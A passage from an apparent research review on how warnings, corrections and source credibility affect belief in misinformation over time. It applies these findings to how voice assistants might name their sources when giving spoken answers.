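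Suppose, using invented numbers, that naming a lifestyle magazine as the source lowers a claim's rating by 0.4 points and having heard the claim before raises it by 0.3. Someone who hears the claim a second time, with the magazine named again, rates it 0.1 points below a new, unsourced claim. If the magazine isn't named the second time and the listener has forgotten it, the claim is rated 0.3 points above a new, unsourced one.

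Nadarevic and colleagues displayed the source while people were judging the statement, so nobody had to remember it. They describe an earlier experiment by Law in which people had to remember the source. Participants read marketing claims from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later they rated the same claims without the sources, along with some new ones. They rated claims from the trustworthy source as truer than claims from the untrustworthy one only if they remembered the source. When they had forgotten it, they rated even claims from the untrustworthy source as truer than new ones.

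Law's results suggest that forgetting a source removes its influence, while the familiarity of the claim continues to raise belief. Kumkale and Albarracín's results partly support this. In the 11 data sets that recorded how many people remembered the reason for doubt, the sleeper effect was larger when fewer people remembered it. But this compares only a few small experiments, and other differences between them may explain the result. Hovland and Weiss's participants also remembered more sources than a simple forgetting explanation would predict.

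People also forget the message. In the studies Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, memory for the content fell considerably between the two tests. Forgetting a warning can increase belief only if people still remember enough of the claim to be influenced by it, or come across the claim again.

### Warnings that wore off in two weeks

If reasons for doubt last longer when they come first, a warning before a false headline should work better than one after it. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested this with 15 political news headlines, three of which they had made up. One group of Americans had to click through a warning to see each false headline. A second group saw the warning directly below the headline, and a third saw it on the next page, after rating the headline's accuracy.

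At first, the warning before the headline worked well. People who saw it rated false headlines that suited their politics 1.28 points lower on a five-point scale than people who hadn't yet seen a warning, and rated those that didn't suit their politics 0.73 points lower. The warnings before and below the headlines also removed most of people's tendency to favour false stories that suited their side.

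Two weeks later, 418 of the original 541 participants rated the headlines again without any warnings. People who had seen the warning before the headline believed the false headlines about as much as people who had seen it afterwards. The warning-first group did slightly better, by 0.29 points, than people who had seen the warning below the headline. Political bias had returned in all three groups. When participants finally sorted the headlines into true and false, they called an average of 1.36 of the three false ones true.

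Grady and colleagues note that this mostly contradicts what sleeper effect research had led them to expect. One possible reason is that people saw the headlines again at the second test, so the stories may have seemed familiar. Among people warned beforehand, those who were surer they had seen a headline in the first session believed it more. The researchers didn't ask whether people remembered the warning.

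The experiment shows that a warning people have to click through can lose most of its advantage over one that comes after the headline. It can't show that the warnings had become useless, because every participant got one. A group that had never been warned might have believed the false headlines even more after two weeks.

Reminders may slow this decline. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tested messages that prepared people for misleading material, such as a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. Some people reread the message about ten days later. Boosters that strengthened memory made the protection last longer.

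### Remembering that a claim was corrected

Corrections last longer when people remember them, according to Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*. They showed American adults real headlines, including false ones such as "Virginia is the No. 1 recipient of federal dollars" (it was California). Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4 and then saw corrections in one of three forms:

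- the false detail again, labelled as false
- the true detail, labelled as true
- the false detail followed by the true one, both labelled

Participants rated the original headlines again straight away, and then either a week later (351 people) or a month later (369 people). Each time, they also rated how sure they were that each headline had been corrected.

All three forms of correction reduced belief in the false headlines at first, especially the two that repeated the false detail with a label. Belief then rose again after all three, but corrections that gave both the false and the true detail worked best after a week and after a month. Repeating only the false detail worked better than giving only the true one after a week, but not after a month. Even then, people believed corrected headlines less than false headlines that nobody had corrected, so the corrections still had some effect.

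People were also most likely to recognise that a headline had been corrected when they had seen both details. Their belief stayed low when they were certain of the correction at both tests, but rose by at least 0.88 standard deviations when they were certain only at the first, returning after a month to about its level before the correction. For some headlines whose correction people never confidently recognised, belief ended up higher than at the start.

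This is an association, so it doesn't prove that remembering a correction keeps belief low. Someone who finds a headline implausible may disbelieve it for that reason and also guess that it was corrected, much as students in Bell and colleagues' study guessed the source of a claim from how plausible it seemed. The evidence that giving both details works better than giving one is stronger, because the researchers assigned the form of correction at random. But people had 16 seconds to look at both details and only eight to look at one, so the extra time may explain some of the advantage.

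### Why a retracted claim keeps its influence

A false claim can continue to affect people's reasoning after it's retracted, even if they remember the retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Unlike the sleeper effect, it doesn't require belief to rise over time, and it can appear within minutes.

Schaper and Bayen (2026) describe a standard test in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. People read that a waterworks has shut down because of dead fish in the water, and that a company had dumped toxic chemicals there. Later they read that there is no evidence against the company and that it followed all the rules. Many still tend to agree that the company should take responsibility.

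One explanation is that people store both the claim and the retraction but fail to retrieve the retraction. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort. In support of this, the effect is stronger when the claim is more familiar and when people remember the retraction less well.

The other explanation is that people don't fully update their understanding of what happened. As they read, they combine the report with their own inferences to build a mental account of the event, which psychologists call a situation model. Removing the chemicals from that account leaves the dead fish unexplained, so people may keep part of the old explanation. This fits the finding that a retraction works better, though often not perfectly, when it includes another cause.

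Hey and colleagues tested the second explanation by asking 435 people how they interpreted the events after the original claim and again after the retraction. Each statement came from either credible journalists or less credible bloggers. When participants knew about the sources beforehand, the original source's credibility affected their final judgments entirely through their interpretation of the events, while the retracting source's credibility affected them only partly through that interpretation. Learning about the sources only after their statements made no difference. The results strongly support incomplete updating, although it couldn't explain all of them.

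Both explanations can be true, but they predict different patterns over time. If people fail to retrieve a correction, the corrected claim should regain influence as the correction becomes harder to remember, which is roughly what Wahlheim and colleagues found. If people never fully updated their account of what happened, the claim should keep some influence from the start, even when they remember the correction well.

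### Discrediting the source of a false claim

People can be given a reason to distrust the source of a claim instead of a correction. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't believe them!* with invented news articles. In one article, a researcher claimed that a blood pressure drug also treated the symptoms of menopause. One version added a gynaecologist saying the claim was false, another disclosed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, and a third included both criticisms. About a minute after reading the articles, participants answered questions such as whether health insurance should cover the drug for menopause.

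The table shows how much 292 people relied on the false claims in the first experiment, from 0 to 10.

| What the article contained | Reliance on the false claim |
|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 |
| False claim, source discredited | 5.17 |
| False claim, corrected | 4.62 |
| False claim, corrected and source discredited | 4.17 |

Discrediting the source removed about 62% of the false claim's effect, and correcting the claim removed about 82%. Doing both removed nearly all of it. But every challenge also told readers to disregard the claim, so these figures don't show what information about the source would have done by itself.

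The second experiment, with 564 people, compared two ways of discrediting a source. Some articles revealed a conflict of interest, and others mentioned a history of false or misleading statements. The source was a person for some participants and a media outlet for others.

| What the article contained | Claim from a person | Claim from a media outlet |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 3.90 | 4.28 |
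| False claim, unchallenged | 6.63 | 6.71 |
| Conflict of interest revealed | 5.09 | 5.18 |
| Poor track record revealed | 4.71 | 5.30 |

Each method removed more than half of the false claim's effect. A poor track record did more damage to a person than to an outlet, perhaps because people expect news organisations to make occasional mistakes. Readers also believed new claims from the same source less. For a person with a poor track record, belief fell from 5.86 to 4.10 out of 10.

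Ecker and colleagues warn that these effects may not last, because they depend on people remembering the source. They tested people after a minute, so their results are weak evidence of whether someone who heard in March that a magazine was unreliable would still distrust its advice in June.

### What this predicts for a voice assistant

Most of these experiments used written text, and none described here tested whether people believed a claim weeks after hearing an assistant say it. Any prediction about spoken answers is therefore an inference.

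When an assistant credits advice to a lifestyle magazine, listeners will probably doubt the advice slightly at first, then less as they forget the source. A weak source lowered ratings by about 0.4 points in Gaiser and Utz's experiments, so belief might rise by up to that much if a listener forgot the source but remembered the advice perfectly. The actual rise would probably be smaller, because people also forget advice and because a brief answer that opens with its source doesn't meet the usual conditions for an absolute sleeper effect (a rise in belief over time).

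More likely, answers from weak and reputable sources become harder to tell apart. If Kumkale and Albarracín's relative sleeper effect applied to spoken answers, it would remove most of the difference of about a third of a standard deviation that Gaiser and Utz measured. That would matter little to a parent who acts on the advice immediately, but more to one who remembers it at the next nosebleed.

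Hearing the advice again could raise belief further. If the assistant named the magazine each time, listeners would have a new reason to doubt the advice but would also find it more familiar. Nadarevic and colleagues' results suggest the two effects would partly cancel out. If the assistant omitted the name the second time, anyone who had forgotten the source would find the advice more familiar without having a new reason to doubt it.

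Suppose an assistant has told a parent to tilt a child's head back and later finds that this was wrong. Wahlheim and colleagues' results favour a correction that includes both the mistake and the right advice, such as "I told you to tilt the head back. That was wrong, and you should lean forward." Saying only "lean forward" doesn't mention the mistake, and saying only "don't tilt the head back" doesn't tell the parent what to do instead. The full correction takes longer to say, and the parent still has to remember it.

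An assistant that corrects itself also differs from the experts in Ecker and colleagues' first experiment, who corrected other people. In earlier experiments by Hey and colleagues, a false claim had more lasting influence when a credible source had made it and less when a credible source retracted it, and the two effects were about equally strong. When the same assistant makes and retracts a claim, greater trust in the assistant could strengthen both the claim and the retraction, so its corrections may not work any better on people who trust it more.

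## When and how should a voice assistant give its source?

A spoken answer has room for only a few words about its source, so designers have to choose where to put them, what they should say, and how much to leave for a screen or a follow-up question. The best evidence on where to put the source comes from a written news report. For most of the other options, researchers have measured what people like or trust, not whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

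### Learning about the source before the claim

When Hey and colleagues had people read about the dead fish at the waterworks, they also varied when readers learned about the sources. The report appeared one paragraph at a time, and readers couldn't go back. In the third paragraph, a man with an ordinary name, such as Paul Wilson, blamed a company for the dead fish. In the sixth, another man retracted the claim.

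A 30-word description portrayed each man either as a journalist who had been right in the past or as a blogger who had spread something false or misleading. Half of the readers saw each man's description just before his statement. The others saw only his name with the statement, answered nine questions about what had happened and what might follow, and then read the description.

After the report, everyone spent 45 minutes on unrelated tasks, such as checking sums and reading The Great Gatsby. They then rated how much they agreed with the retracted claim and with statements that followed from it. The table shows how much a credible source changed their agreement compared with a less credible source, in standard deviations calculated from the published model.

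| Whose credibility varied | Description first | Description afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The man making the claim | +0.70 | +0.06 |
| The man retracting it | −0.64 | −0.10 |

Credibility mattered a good deal to readers who learned about it first. Neither figure in the last column differs significantly from zero. Before reading the retraction, some of the readers in that column had learned that the claim came from an unreliable blogger, but they were no more willing to give it up.

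A late description might have a small effect. The margins of error allow for an effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation, which is as large as the effect of a weak source on Gaiser and Utz's listeners. Hey and colleagues also chose the 45-minute delay because they thought a late description might affect judgments for a while and then fade. A parent who acts on nosebleed advice straight away might therefore take account of a source named at the end. The researchers also didn't check whether readers remembered the descriptions when they were tested, so forgetting could explain part of the result.

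### Within a single sentence

Hey and colleagues advise people who provide information to disclose the source as early as possible. For a voice assistant, this seems to favour "According to the health ministry, lean forward" over "Lean forward, says the health ministry".

But their experiment only weakly supports that choice. In the second sentence, the listener hears the name a second or two after the advice. The readers who got late descriptions answered seven open questions in writing and gave two ratings before they learned anything about the man's reliability. They had time to settle on an explanation of the dead fish, while a listener halfway through a sentence has barely begun to think about the advice.

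Every reader also saw the man's name with his statement, and only the information about whether to trust him came late. A listener who hears "says the health ministry" already knows roughly how far to trust a health ministry, so they can judge the source as soon as they hear its name.

Whether the source comes before or after the information probably matters more in long answers. If an assistant talks for a minute about whether e-cigarettes are safe, then adds that the information came from a shop that sells them, the listener may have already made up their mind, as parents seem to have done in Greenberg and Miller's radio experiment.

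Naming the source first has a practical advantage even in short answers, because people may stop listening, interrupt or leave once they have heard what they need. But it delays the advice by about two seconds, and in a longer answer listeners may not know how much the attribution covers. If the assistant says, "According to the health ministry, lean forward and pinch your nose. You can also hold ice against it," it is unclear whether the ministry recommends the ice. A written answer can put a link after each sentence, but a spoken one needs a few more words, such as "the ministry also suggests" or "another site suggests".

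### Saying what kind of source it is

Naming a source helps listeners judge a claim only if they know something about that source. In Hey and colleagues' experiment, readers who saw only a man's name agreed with his claim about as much as readers who were told he was a credible journalist. If listeners react the same way, "according to Glow Weekly" (an invented magazine) might be as convincing as "according to the health ministry".

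An assistant could say "according to the lifestyle magazine Glow Weekly" instead. That fits Hey and colleagues' advice to tell people enough about a source for them to decide whether to believe it. But this short label may not be enough, because the descriptions in the experiment also gave an example of the man's past reporting. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 30-word description takes 12 seconds, twice as long as the nosebleed advice. And if an assistant called its source unreliable, listeners could reasonably wonder why it had used that source.

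When people learn only later how credible a source is, Hey and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, repeating the claim along with the information about its source. An assistant would say, "The advice to tilt your head back came from a lifestyle magazine," instead of "That came from a lifestyle magazine." Repeating the claim could help people connect it with its source, as Wahlheim and colleagues' more detailed corrections seem to have done, but it also makes a possibly false claim more familiar.

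### Adding confidence and limitations

Listeners can't tell from a source's name how sure the assistant is or what might be wrong with its answer. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, tested explanations of the source, the assistant's confidence and the answer's limitations on 160 American crowd workers. Each worker rated ten short answers to questions such as how the US had reacted to the Black Lives Matter movement. Some workers got good answers, and others got versions that the researchers had made incomplete, one-sided or factually wrong.

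Most of the workers also got explanations:

| Explanation | How it appeared | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A passage that opened on request, with a link to the page | A passage on the general topic that didn't support the answer |
| Confidence | A percentage in a sentence, or bars like a phone's signal indicator | Low confidence in a good answer, or high confidence in a poor one |
| Limitations | A sentence after the answer, or a warning box | A warning about an irrelevant problem |

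The experiment showed all of these on a screen. An assistant could read the sentences about confidence and limitations aloud, but the experiment didn't test that.

People rated answers with accurate explanations slightly more useful than answers with noisy explanations. But they rated answers with no explanation most useful, whether the answers were good or poor. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that explanations either clutter an answer or make people more critical of it. Clutter is a reason to leave explanations out, but people should be critical of poor answers, so the second possibility is a reason to keep them.

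The experiment could have separated perceived usefulness from discernment, since it varied the quality of both the answers and the explanations. However, the researchers analysed the effects of each separately and don't report whether accurate explanations widened the gap between ratings of good and poor answers. There were also only 16 people in each of the ten groups. The results are therefore evidence about perceived usefulness but not about discernment.

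Eighteen workers commented that the information about confidence or limitations had helped them understand what the system could and couldn't do, but workers who had seen noisy explanations praised those explanations too. No worker mentioned that a source didn't match its answer, although they could read the passage. A listener who hears only the source's name has even less chance of noticing a mismatch.

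*Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (Łajewska, 2024) describes two other crowdsourcing experiments that led to a similar conclusion. People spotted one-sided answers more easily than factual errors or invalid sources. Łajewska concludes that naming a source isn't enough and that systems should say explicitly what might be inaccurate.

The most useful caveat for a voice assistant to give may be the date of its source. If Alexa did take its answer about Telegram from a 2018 article, adding "this article is from 2018" would have revealed the problem. A date is also easier for an assistant to get right than an estimate of its own confidence, although web pages sometimes have misleading dates.

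### How long people will listen

These additions make responses longer, and assistants may already use more words than they need. In *Keep it Short*, Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022) had 72 people make eight common requests to a voice assistant in a web browser. The assistant answered each request in a full sentence and in two shorter styles that used only keywords or a brief confirmation.

Haas and colleagues found that people rated the short replies about as useful and likeable as full sentences, and more efficient, especially after commands. There was no clear overall favourite. The keyword style was the most popular for five of the eight requests, but people preferred full sentences for news, perhaps because they were used to hearing it that way. The study didn't test whether short replies made errors easier to notice.

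They also recorded how Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant answered when asked how many people live in the US. Each replied in a full sentence that gave a figure and the year it applied to, but none named a source. The figures ranged from 328 to 332 million because the years differed, so the year was worth including. A keyword reply such as "331 million, Census Bureau, 2020" would name a source and still be shorter than most of those sentences. However, the full sentences repeat the question's topic, which lets listeners notice when the assistant has misheard them.

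Spoken answers of the same length can also be easier or harder to take in. Zamani and colleagues list recommendations that Vtyurina and others drew from comparing spoken with written search results. Spoken results should vary in tone and avoid abbreviations, cut-off sentences and repeated terms. Following these recommendations can make attribution less clear or longer. Naming the ministry before every sentence makes clear who said what, but is repetitive. Saying an organisation's full name takes longer than using its initials, but helps listeners who don't know what the initials stand for.

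Emphasizing words adds almost no time to a spoken answer. Zamani and colleagues describe experiments in which Chuklin and others changed the pitch, pauses and speed of spoken search results to emphasize words, much as bold type does on a web page. Some kinds of emphasis helped people identify relevant results. This comes closer to testing judgment than asking people what they like, although a relevant result can still be wrong.

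An assistant could stress the words "lifestyle magazine" in the same way. The stress would have to sound deliberate, because listeners associate slower speech and rising pitch with uncertainty or even dishonesty. A pause before the magazine's name might make the assistant seem unsure where it got the advice.

### Sending the source to a screen

A link sent to a phone takes no listening time, and the listener doesn't have to remember the source. A parent who wants to check the nosebleed advice in June can look for the link the assistant sent in March. The main problem is that people rarely open sources, even when they're already looking at a screen.

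Some people also distrust links. In *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses* (Kang and Rau, 2025), 300 people used a voice assistant whose replies a researcher secretly controlled. A third were children aged 6 to 11, a third adults aged 22 to 59, and the rest were aged 66 to 79. The replies came in seven forms that combined pictures, text and links.

The younger adults trusted all seven forms. The oldest group trusted pictures and text but was wary of links because of online scams. Children had little trust in links, largely because their parents had warned them, and even less in text with a link. This wariness is sensible, since opening an unexpected link can do more harm than believing a wrong answer to a trivial question.

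Kang and Rau measured trust in the replies, so their results don't show whether links helped any age group reject a wrong answer. But they suggest that a link shouldn't be the only way to learn the source. The phone could show the source's name, the date and the sentence that supports the answer, with the link underneath. An older person could then compare that sentence with the spoken answer without opening the link.

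A link sent to a phone may be useful even to blind people, who can't glance at the screen. A screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, lets them move through a page by heading or line and go back to a sentence they missed. They can do much less of that with an answer from a smart speaker. The assistant would need to tell them it had sent the link, because they wouldn't see it appear.

### Letting listeners ask

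An assistant could give its source only when people ask. The interactive functions that Gaiser suggests could be as simple as a command like "Who says so?" or "Read me the original." According to IWM, Gaiser cautions that these will work only if people use them rather than accept the first answer. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on such functions yet.

Giving the source only on request saves a lot of time. Suppose naming a source takes two seconds, asking for one and hearing the reply takes ten, and listeners ask after 5% of answers (an invented figure). Naming the source every time adds two seconds per answer, while giving it on request adds half a second on average.

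People who believe a wrong answer have little reason to ask about it. Reminding them that they are listening to a machine may not help. In *Voices of Authority?!* (Hebbel-Seeger, 2026), 60 people heard the same AI-generated educational podcast but got different information about its origin. Those who knew that AI had made it reported significantly less need to check its facts. The study is small and measured only what people said, but it suggests that an "AI-generated" label can reassure people as well as warn them.

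A listener who has to ask for the source hears it after the answer. If Hey and colleagues' findings carry over, someone who has already thought through the answer may go on believing it even after learning that it came from a poor source. Reading out the original sentence would probably help more than naming the source, because the listener could hear whether it matched the answer. This could have exposed the error in Full Fact's northern lights case, but only if the assistant had read out the verdict as well as the claim.

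An assistant that can estimate its own uncertainty could offer to read the source unprompted: "I'm not sure about the ten minutes. Shall I read you the ministry's advice?" That would reach people who wouldn't have thought to ask. But models often sound certain when they are wrong, so it would miss many of the answers that most need checking.

### Choosing when to spend the time

The times in this table are estimates based on a speaking rate of 150 words a minute. The last column gives results from the experiments closest to each option.

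| Option | Extra listening time | What the listener has to remember | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name before the claim | 2 seconds | The name | Agreement with a retracted claim, in writing |
| Label such as "the lifestyle magazine" | 1 second more | The kind of source | Effect of a much longer description, in writing |
| Confidence, date or other limitation | 2–4 seconds | The warning and what it applies to | Perceived usefulness, in writing |
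| Emphasis on the source | Under 1 second | Nothing extra | Finding relevant results, in speech |
| Source on a phone | None, or 3 seconds to announce it | That it is there | Trust in different forms of reply |
| Source on request | None unless the listener asks | That they can ask | Apparently none |

None of these measurements shows whether the option improves listeners' discernment. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which links improved readers' discernment.

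Naming a source adds only two seconds to an answer, but someone who asks ten questions a day would spend about two hours a year listening to source names. Timers and sums have no source worth naming. A wrong answer about health, money or news, however, can do much more harm than a two-second delay.

Designers should base the rule for naming sources on the type of question, not on how respectable the source is. If the assistant names its source for every health answer, listeners will hear when the answer comes from a lifestyle magazine as well as when it comes from the health ministry, including when the name gives them a reason to doubt the answer.

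A reasonable default for a health question might be: "According to the health ministry, lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten minutes. I've sent the page to your phone." This takes about ten seconds to say, compared with five for the advice alone. For something more urgent, such as a choking child, the instructions should come first and the source can wait until the child is breathing.
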